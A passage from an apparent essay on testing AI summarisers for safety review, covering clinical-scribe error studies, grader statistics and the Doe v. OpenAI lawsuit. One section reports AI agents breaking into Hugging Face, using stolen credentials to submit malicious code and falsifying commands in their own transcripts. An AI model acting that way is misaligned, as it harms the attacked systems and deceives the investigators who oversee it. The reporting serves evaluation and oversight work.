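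These three studies used staged consultations, but *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real patients at the University of California, Davis. Physicians there rated 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

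Yet the median score was 4 out of 4. Each draft could earn one point for each of four qualities and lost 0.2 points for each step of severity. A draft whose only fault was a fabrication of the highest severity therefore still scored 3 out of 4. OpenAI's average could hide a similar minority of bad summaries.

Unlike safety reviewers, who have no memory of the conversations they review, the physicians had been in the room, and most rated the draft the same day. But they still worked from memory and may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out.

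Some of these errors happen because a scribe mishears speech, so they would not occur with typed chats. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, about a fifth of the transcription errors reached the note. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review, reports that in psychiatric settings the software missed about one in five terms related to depression and did worse on remarks about self-harm. Similar errors may occur when people talk to a chatbot aloud.

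### Social work records

British social workers use similar tools for notes on their clients. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 of them across 17 local authorities, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). Parker (2026), who works at the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025, and that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic because it saved them time.

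They had also caught serious mistakes, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. One told the institute that a summary had indicated suicidal ideation when "at no point did the client actually, you know, talk about suicidal ideation", according to Social Work Today. In safety review, that mistake could lead to an emergency call or an alarming message to a teenager's parents.

Nobody knows how often these summaries are wrong. The institute relied on interviews and did not compare notes with recordings, so it heard only of mistakes that somebody had noticed. Parker reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours, and the quick ones presumably noticed fewer mistakes. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records, which would mean that checking missed at least some of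 them. Local authorities have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy to help them choose one.

### Dropped qualifiers

Some errors are systematic, and these can do more damage than random ones because a second summary is likely to repeat them. For example, models tend to drop the words that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It checked whether the summaries turned statements about certain people into statements about people in general, changed past tense to present tense, or turned findings into recommendations.

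One medical abstract reported that a drug at two weekly doses had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3's contained one. For three versions of Claude, the number ranged from 19 to 40, and none of the three differed clearly from the originals in statistical terms.

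Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer summaries with such claims. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, cut the odds by 76%. Asgari and colleagues had more success with more specific instructions. Their better version dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life and death, and told the model to record, among other things, which symptoms the patient did not have. Major omissions over 25 notes fell from 24 to 10.

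Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of scientific prose, and some of the wordings they counted are harmless. But the same changes could distort a summary of a chat. Suppose a user writes, "When I was drinking, I sometimes thought about hurting him." A model that drops the past tense, the condition and the "sometimes" would write "The user thinks about hurting a man", which presents a past episode as a current risk. The third change, from finding to recommendation, would turn a description of the conversation into advice to ban the user.

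### Differences by sex

A summary may also change with the sex of the person it describes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, copied the care records of 617 older people in London and changed only the person's sex in each copy. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

Summaries by Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no difference between men and women on any measure. Those by Gemma, a Google model from the same year, used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Gemma's summary for one man listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for a woman with the identical record had "subsequent health complications". A care manager who read only the summaries might well give the man priority.

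The difference came from what Gemma left out or softened. Rickman searched the output of all four models for 54 medical terms that were missing from the records and found only 18 invented diagnoses. A faithfulness check would have passed nearly all of these summaries, because a vague phrase like "health complications" is still accurate.

The models were small and are now old, and the texts were at most 500 words long. Many chats would not reveal the user's sex to a summariser. Ramnath and colleagues found no case in which the model assumed a speaker's identity, which they attribute partly to the neutral names "Human" and "Assistant" in their transcripts. But people often mention a husband, a pregnancy or a first name. If a summariser used in safety review behaved like Gemma, it might describe a man's distress more bluntly than a woman's, and the woman might wait longer for help. Rickman did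 not test threats, so it is unknown whether summaries of them would show the same pattern.

### How people compare

Human summaries contain errors too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by scribe technology. The table shows its ratings alongside those from the study of emergency handoffs.

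| Study | Quality rated, out of 5 | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Accuracy | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Thoroughness | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* | Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
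| *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* | Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |

People were somewhat more accurate in both studies, but the results differ on who left out less. Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), physicians' notes scored modestly higher overall than AI-generated ones. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe matched human scribes for adults but did worse for children. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less.

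The best version in that study had 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. The researchers compared their results with an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged 1 error and 4 omissions. That is a good result for the machine, but the researchers worked for Tortus AI, started from prompts used in its product, and refined them on the same consultations they used for scoring. The machine would probably do a little worse on new conversations.

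People most clearly outperformed models at keeping qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds that a summary made a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that about five times as many summaries made broad claims. The experts were writing for other doctors, and press officers might have done worse.

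### Whether newer models do better

The models have clearly improved over the long run. Asgari and colleagues report that a 2022 study found 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note with BART, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 averaged 0.4 errors and 3.8 omissions per note in Asgari and colleagues' own experiments, though different people counted them.

Over shorter periods, improvement is less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the models they tested in March 2025 dropped more qualifiers than the models they had first tested a year earlier. They suspect that training on human ratings is part of the cause, because raters may prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Gemma showed larger differences between men and women than BART did, although Gemma was five years newer.

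*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for a recent scribe that also uses visual input. It got 46 of 2,160 entries wrong, or 2%. It was filling in medication histories with fixed fields for details such as names and doses, which leaves less room for misjudgement than summarising somebody's state of mind. It still recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

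Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and probably invent less, but they may not keep more hedges or treat men and women more alike. The studies that looked at those two problems found that a newer model could be worse. OpenAI's scores are from May 2026, but the company hasn't named the model that wrote the summaries or published scores for an earlier one, so outsiders can't tell whether 4.34 is an improvement.

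## Testing a summariser before reviewers rely on it

A company has to test its own summariser on the conversations its reviewers handle. It can't take its error rate from these studies, because they tested other models on other kinds of conversation.

Testers should start from the decision the summary will inform, because it determines which facts matter. A retraction may decide whether reviewers refer a user to the police. The user's age and any mention of a method of self-harm matter more when reviewers are considering whether to notify a teenager's parents, so a summary that works well for the first decision could be useless for the second.

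Next, the testers list the facts that would change the decision, preferably as questions they can ask about any conversation. Is the target real? Is there a weapon, and whose is it? Did the user take the threat back? Questions work better than a list of facts because "the transcript doesn't mention a weapon" is also an answer, so the testers can mark a summary wrong if it invents a rifle. They should write the questions before they look at any summaries, or they may end up choosing questions to fit what the summariser includes.

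### Choosing the conversations

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious threat, a random sample of 500 would include none about 95% of the time, and the test would mostly measure how well the model summarises homework help and recipes. Testers should instead draw a set number of conversations from each risk category, such as threats and self-harm. They should also add harmless conversations that look dangerous, like the nurse's question about insulin.

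If all the threats in the sample come from conversations that the company's classifiers flagged, the sample will leave out the threats those classifiers miss. User reports and old police cases can supply some of them.

A sample with so many serious cases won't give the error rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, testers multiply each category's error rate by its share of real traffic and add the results.

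### Marking and scoring

Two people read each transcript and answer the questions separately before seeing the summary, because someone who reads the summary first will tend to look for what it mentions and may miss what it leaves out. The two then compare their answers and settle any differences, and the agreed answers become the key.

Testers should record how often the two disagreed, since frequent disagreement suggests that the questions are unclear. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

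κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, two eye doctors rated a model's answers to patients' questions. Their agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for accuracy and 0.57 for completeness, so even specialists may find it harder to agree on what is missing than on what is wrong.

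The testers then split each summary into single claims. "The user owns a rifle and threatened a former manager" contains two. This is slow, but people who give a summary one overall mark miss errors, as Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) showed in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open-weight models check every sentence of summaries from four test datasets. Depending on the dataset, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had marked as faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator checked 78 of the rejected sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some sentences that people had approved also contained an unsupported claim, so splitting a summary into sentences isn't enough.

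To test faithfulness, the testers check each claim in the summary against the transcript. To test coverage, they ask whether someone with only the summary would answer each question in the key correctly. The coverage test also catches statements that are true but misleading, like the one about the knife.

Finally, testers weight the errors by consequence. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* had reviewers rate how much harm each error could do, and found that the average error had low potential for harm. Like OpenAI's average score for factuality, that figure could hide a few serious errors. Suppose one summariser makes 30 small slips in 100 summaries and another leaves out five retractions. With a weight of 1 for a slip and 10 for an error that could change the decision, they score 30 and 50, so the second is worse despite making fewer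 errors. The weights are arbitrary, so testers should also report the number of summaries with a decision-changing error, which the calculations below use.

### How many summaries are enough

Suppose the testers check 300 summaries and find no decision-changing errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A summariser with a 1% error rate would therefore pass the test about 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%.

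By the rule of three, after *n* summaries without an error, the upper limit of the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% after 30 summaries and 0.1% after 3,000.

When the testers do find errors, they need a range around the observed rate *r*. A common choice is the Wilson interval, in which *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

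Ten bad summaries in 500 give an observed rate of 2% and an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the company's limit was 1%, the summariser has failed, but if it was 3%, the test is inconclusive.

Both formulas assume that the observations are independent. Claims from the same summary aren't, because a model that misreads a conversation may get several of them wrong together. So *n* should be the number of conversations, which is 10 if 300 claims come from summaries of ten conversations.

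A single overall figure can also hide a group of users whom the summariser serves badly. In this invented result, all ten errors are in Portuguese conversations:

| Language | Summaries | With a decision-changing error | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 450 | 0 | 0% to 0.7% |
| Portuguese | 50 | 10 (20%) | 11% to 33% |
| Both | 500 | 10 (2%) | 1.1% to 3.6% |

The combined figure of 2% doesn't describe either language. The same can happen with categories of risk, if a model summarises threats well but leaves out that a story is fiction. Separate figures for five categories in four languages would require 6,000 summaries, with 300 for each of the 20 groups. Where a company can't find 300 conversations of one kind, it can report the wide range that a smaller sample gives and have reviewers use the transcripts for that group.

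Published research offers little evidence of how well a summariser will work on unfamiliar text. Of the 30 studies of medical summarisation that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* discusses, 87% used only English texts, and just two tested a model on data from institutions or patients not involved in its development.

### What model graders can and cannot do

When there are many summaries to check, another language model can grade them. Model graders often agree well with people. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader and physicians classified real exchanges between patients and an AI system and agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested graders on clinical summaries, which are closer to safety summaries. Its best grader reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human experts, where 1 is perfect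 agreement.

A high rate of agreement can mean very little when errors are rare. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared graders with people on 130 short readouts from a coding model. People accepted 122 of the readouts and rejected eight. GPT-5 agreed with them on 122 of the 130, or 93.8%, but caught only one of the eight rejected readouts. A grader that accepted everything would also have scored 93.8%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was already about 92.5%, so GPT-5's kappa was (0.938 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925), or about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69. Testers should therefore ask for the catch rate as well as the agreement rate, although eight cases are too few to establish it for either model.

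Testers can correct a grader's average if they know how often it errs in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Applied to summaries, *a* is the share of supported claims that the grader accepts and *b* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

true faithfulness = (grader's score + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

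Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.7 and the grader accepts 87% of the claims. The estimate of true faithfulness is then (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 95%. The grader's 87% understated the summariser's faithfulness, even though the grader missed 30% of the errors.

People have to mark a sample of claims by hand to find *a* and *b*. With a grader of this quality and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 marked examples to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is still far too wide to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. The correction applies only to the average, so it can't identify which summaries are wrong, and that is what matters to the person a summary describes.

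Model graders are also weaker at judging coverage and harm, which safety reviewers need most. In the study with the eye doctors, the grader's kappa with the senior doctor was 0.79 for accuracy but 0.44 for completeness. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in healthcare, found that they match clinicians better on factual support than on harm. People should therefore write the answer key and weight its items by consequence, even if a model then checks individual claims against the transcript.

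Using several graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured how often the same models were wrong about the same pairs. For *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, the number of independent graders they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Ten graders built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. On a test of safety-related responses, their majority vote was right 68% of the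 time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

The summariser and the grader can share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When one model graded another, it accepted the mistakes it would have made itself. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If a summariser takes "I'll make him pay" as a threat of violence when the user was talking about a debt, a similar grader may well make the same mistake and accept the summary.

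Choosing a grader from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because Hossain and colleagues found errors to be about as correlated across companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of grader, and using each vendor's more capable version didn't remove them.

A grader may also favour its own writing. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had five models grade one another's summaries and left out each model's grades for itself. Including them reversed some of the rankings between human and machine summaries. The graders in that study consistently rated human summaries higher for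 faithfulness. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), by contrast, nearly all the graders increasingly preferred machine-written summaries as their wording diverged from that of the human-written ones. A company that compares its summariser with its own staff could therefore find either one better, depending on the grader and what it asks the grader to rate.

Graders are most useful as extra readers. The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues found real errors that people had missed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people recheck existing labels alongside those of two models, and concluded that fixed labels are a limited standard. Testers can send a person every claim the grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, because only the sample can reveal errors that the grader and the summariser have in common.

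### After a change

The company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. A newer model isn't always better, as the research on dropped qualifiers showed, and one added sentence in the instructions can change what the model leaves out. Testers can reuse the transcripts and the key, so they only have to score the new summaries.

If staff keep adjusting the instructions until the summaries do well on the same transcripts, the score will be too high, so they need a second set of transcripts that they don't use for tuning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) did this with a grader of faithfulness. Its researchers marked 540 examples by hand to tune the grader's instructions and another 108 to check the result. They marked the examples without seeing the grader's scores or which model had written each text.

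The grader also needs to be checked again for each new summariser. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by *a* + *b* − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. Gemma 4 31B, grading answers to biology questions, scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. When Fiedler used one model's figures to correct the other's results, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. The study used exam answers, but a company that reused its old grader figures for a new summariser could likewise mistake a decline for an improvement.

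*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the same grading model, given the same instructions, can rate the same text differently on different runs. Testers should repeat some of the grading before they attribute a small change in the score to the summariser.

### SafetyScan

Testers who can't find enough serious conversations can make them. Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025), in *SafetyScan*, did this to test a tool that uses a language model to search counselling transcripts for anything concerning. They started with 37 conversations in which an AI counsellor had talked with young adults about hazardous drinking. Human raters had already confirmed that these contained nothing concerning. The researchers then made a copy of each and inserted one concerning statement, which they had generated at random from five categories:

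- a risk to the client's safety, such as suicidal thoughts
- a treatment recommendation without support
- an inappropriate comment by the counsellor
- discriminatory language
- an invented detail of the client's history

SafetyScan caught 34 of the 37 inserted statements (92%) and raised no false alarms on the 37 originals. It missed two inappropriate comments and one treatment recommendation, none of which the researchers considered critical.

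Each transcript appeared both with and without the statement, so the difference in results must come from the statement, not the rest of the conversation. But the sample was small, so the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from about 79% to 97%, and by the rule of three, the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. If the five categories were about equal in size, each had only seven or eight statements. Even if the summariser caught all seven statements about a client's safety, it could still miss a third of such statements in the long run.

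SafetyScan picks out passages rather than writing summaries, but the same design would work for a summariser. Testers could insert a retraction or a real address into a conversation and check whether the summary includes it. They would know the right answer without having to search for it. However, an inserted sentence may stand out from the text around it, and real danger can build up over weeks without any single alarming statement. These tests can add to a sample of real conversations but can't replace it.

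### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the records. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

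METR's investigators could check some of this work against known answers. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they had an analysis agent look for the senders of 100 random messages that the agents under investigation had sent one another. It found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages and the likely source of six more. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. The Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 starts slightly lower, at 94.6%.

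The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened. To test their method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test was a poor measure of accuracy in stretches without them. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found their estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

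Checking what the analysis agents had missed was harder. An early search for deception failed to detect that some agents had falsified the commands in their own transcripts. A later search for this falsification found 96 transcripts but missed cases the investigators already knew about, so they reported "at least 96". They also merged two categories of tampering because another classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart.

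In its written accounts of what agents had done, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. A safety summariser with the same tendency might repeat a user's excuse as fact. GPT-5.6 Sol also wasn't independent of the agents it was analysing, since about 5% of those in the attack ran on it. METR saw no specific sign that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, but couldn't rule it out.

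The investigators spot-checked the analysis but couldn't read deeply enough to verify every anecdote in their report. Where they couldn't, they relied on summaries instead of the source material that the summaries should have led them to. They caught some errors only after a while, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data, and expected that others remained. They believed a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team could have read that much in six days.

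In a letter to Altman soon afterwards, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited the possible errors in the AI-assisted analysis while pressing OpenAI to release the logs.

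## Reading a conversation title, with Doe v. OpenAI as the example

Sometimes outsiders know nothing about a conversation except its title. In April 2026 a woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the company had known her former boyfriend was dangerous and had let him keep using ChatGPT. Her evidence included the titles of two conversations in his account, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Neither she nor her lawyers had read the conversations when they filed the suit.

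### The ban, the appeals and the lawsuit

*Complaint* (Doe, 2026) describes the man as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Doe alleges that months of heavy use of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, convinced him that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. He also had ChatGPT write reports about her that looked like clinical assessments, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%.

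On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and he appealed. At 1:44 pm that day, OpenAI wrote that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. The man later complained that this review had taken 33 minutes. He appealed again, and at 12:13 pm on 29 August OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. It apologised and restored his access. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), a sworn statement, includes these emails, which Doe has because the man copied her in on his correspondence with the company.

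OpenAI gave no reason for either decision and signed both emails "The OpenAI team". Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team made the second decision and called the ban a "mistake", but the reinstatement email doesn't use that word or mention a reviewer. She claims personal knowledge only of matters concerning herself. She makes her other allegations, including those about the reviewer, "upon information and belief", meaning she believes them but has not witnessed them.

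The timing of one email is also unclear. Doe quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement of an appeal as if it came before the first decision. But the copy attached to her declaration is timestamped 2:33 pm on 29 August, more than two hours after OpenAI reinstated the man. He was still getting a deactivated-account error, so he may have appealed a third time, or OpenAI may have sent the same text twice.

The man suspected that the word "aerosolized" had triggered the label. This is plausible, since his files included a report on aerosol mechanics and airway biology and another on how breathing adapts to chemical stimuli. A classifier for chemical or biological weapons might well flag such language. If that is what happened, OpenAI was right to withdraw this label, even though the man was a danger to Doe for other reasons.

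Doe argues that the user's later arrest proved the ban right, and that OpenAI withdrew only the penalty, not its finding about his conduct. The arrest came more than four months later and can't show what he had been typing in August. OpenAI may have kept its finding, since it never wrote that the label was wrong. But a company that still believed a user was working on weapons of mass destruction probably wouldn't apologise for the inconvenience.

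After the reinstatement, the man complained that he was still blocked and that OpenAI had not restored his paid subscription. One of his messages linked to a ChatGPT report that identified Doe by her full name. An employee who signed as Danica replied on 31 August with advice on logging in. The man wrote back that he needed help very fast, that it was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing about 215 scientific papers too quickly to read them. He also listed more than 100 files from his account.

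On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. She named him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports, and asked the company to ban him permanently and preserve his data. OpenAI's support team replied the next day that what she described was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. It added that it takes "appropriate action" where it identifies violations, but Doe heard nothing more. The complaint treats the reply as a promise to act, although OpenAI had made action conditional on finding a violation.

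Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility, but the state failed to transfer him in time. On 8 April a court ordered his release, and Doe sued the next day.

In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe asked the court to keep the man off ChatGPT and to make OpenAI warn other potential victims and hand over his chat logs. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had argued that banning someone from ChatGPT for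 every purpose could violate the right to free speech, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* reports from an assistant's notes of the hearing.

OpenAI has said little in public about the facts. It told reporters in April that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI also said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, unless OpenAI meant when her lawyers first contacted it. No one appears to have reported the contents of the logs or the outcome of the May hearing.

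### What the screenshot can date

Doe acknowledges in a footnote to the complaint that she did not have direct access to the man's chat logs. She knew the two titles from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September 2025, four weeks after OpenAI reinstated him. The screenshot showed a list of titles beside an open conversation, which contained a letter about children who struggle to breathe, with a link to an article on sleep apnea. She did not notice the titles at the time.

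Yet in the second paragraph of the complaint, she places both conversations in the account that a reviewer examined on 29 August. The screenshot shows only that they existed by late September. He could have started them months before it was taken or that same morning.

Doe also uses the titles to argue that the man's hostility kept growing after OpenAI restored his account. The same conversation can't easily support both arguments. If it ended before 29 August, the reviewer could have seen it, but it isn't evidence of what the man did afterwards. If it began in September, it could show that he was getting worse, but the reviewer couldn't have seen it. A conversation that he started before the ban and resumed later might support both arguments, though the reviewer would have had only the first part. The times in the transcript would show which case applies.

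The application for the restraining order makes the sequence even less clear. In it, Doe mentions her November report to OpenAI and then gives the screenshot as an example of how the harassment "continued to escalate". Someone who read only the application would probably conclude that the man sent the screenshot in November or later.

She also argues that OpenAI would have found the titles if it had properly reviewed the account after her November report. The dates do not raise the same problem for this argument, because the screenshot was already seven weeks old by then. A reviewer could have found the titles unless the man had deleted or renamed the conversations.

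### "Fetal suffocation calculation"

Doe takes both titles as signs that ChatGPT had begun "consulting on violent plans against third parties". The law professor Eugene Volokh disagrees about the one on fetuses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*. He suggests, while calling this guesswork, that it probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their fetuses.

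The exhibits strongly support this reading. One file in the man's list is titled "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", and another concerns an "Unseen Fetal Hypoxia Catastrophe". A third analyses the claim that there are 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night. Working out that figure would also explain the word "calculation". Doe reproduces all three file names in the complaint, three pages before she presents the conversation title as evidence of "violent and deeply disturbing subject matter".

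The title also sounds more violent than the file names. One person can suffocate another, whereas "hypoxia" is a medical term for a lack of oxygen. If ChatGPT wrote the title, it may have replaced the man's technical language with an everyday word, making a theory about breathing sound like a method of killing. This resembles the invented title "Lethal insulin dose", which left out the nurse and the patient.

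If Volokh is right, the conversation may still have been worrying. A man who believes that hundreds of millions of babies are choking every night, and that only he can stop it, may be seriously ill. A reviewer looking for signs of delusion would have had good reason to read the conversation, even if it contained no plan to hurt anyone.

### "Violence list expansion"

The other title is harder to explain. Doe calls it "an unmistakable warning that immediate intervention was required", given that OpenAI had already flagged the man for mass casualty weapons and he was behaving delusionally. She reads it to mean that he was probably adding people to a list of targets.

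But the title doesn't mention people. A "violence list" might contain targets, weapons, violent acts or violent words. "Expansion" suggests that somebody wanted to add to an existing list, but not who had written it or what it was for. The man's files show that he collected words and phrases, including misleading expressions about breathing and new names for old diseases. He also had files called "Crucifixion as Airway Horror" and "Indictment: Profiting from Respiratory Illness and Suppressing Airway Truth". He could have been listing violent vocabulary, or cruelties he blamed on medicine. These are only possibilities, because none of the files matches this title nearly as well as the files on asphyxiation match the other one.

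His conduct makes Doe's reading more plausible than it would be for most users. He threatened her, and prosecutors charged him with violent offences, but both came later, so a reviewer in August could not have taken them into account. The reports about her already existed by then, and if the reviewer saw them, they were a better reason for concern than an ambiguous title.

The "Mass Casualty Weapons" label doesn't help much in choosing between the readings. Doe cites the label as a reason to take the title seriously, and cites the title to show that OpenAI should have kept the ban. But if research on breathing triggered the classifier, the label isn't evidence that the list was about victims. The label and the title would support each other only if each had some independent basis in the man's messages.

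A reviewer who saw "Violence list expansion" in a flagged account should have opened the conversation. The case would have been urgent if the conversation contained Doe's name and address, but the reviewer could have moved on if it contained only synonyms for "attack". The title alone would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to ban the man or call the police.

### How the reviewer came to have "found" the titles

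Doe alleges that the reviewer examined an account containing the titles, but she does not quite allege that the reviewer read them. Her allegation could be true even if the reviewer's screen showed only the flagged messages. Journalists made this distinction less clear as they retold the story.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the safety team reviewed the account's activity, "which included a conversation titled 'Violence list expansion'". The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that the reviewer restored the account "even though" the logs contained such titles. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) goes further, reporting that the reviewer allegedly reinstated the man "despite finding" chat logs with the two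 titles.

Daily Journal also quotes Nathan Mubasher, a business and health care attorney, who called the reinstatement a decision by "a human being with full information". By this point, two titles from a September screenshot had become part of what an employee supposedly knew in August. The journalists attributed the story to the lawsuit and didn't present it as established. But someone reading only the article would have no reason to ask whether the conversations existed on the day of the review, or whether the reviewer could see their titles.

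OpenAI could answer both questions from its own records. Doe asked the court for early access to the man's chat logs and to the company's internal communications about the flag and the reinstatement. She also wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from reversing safety flags "without documented review and justification", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). If the reviewer had recorded which conversations they opened and why they lifted the ban, nobody would have to infer either from a screenshot.

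### What remains without the titles

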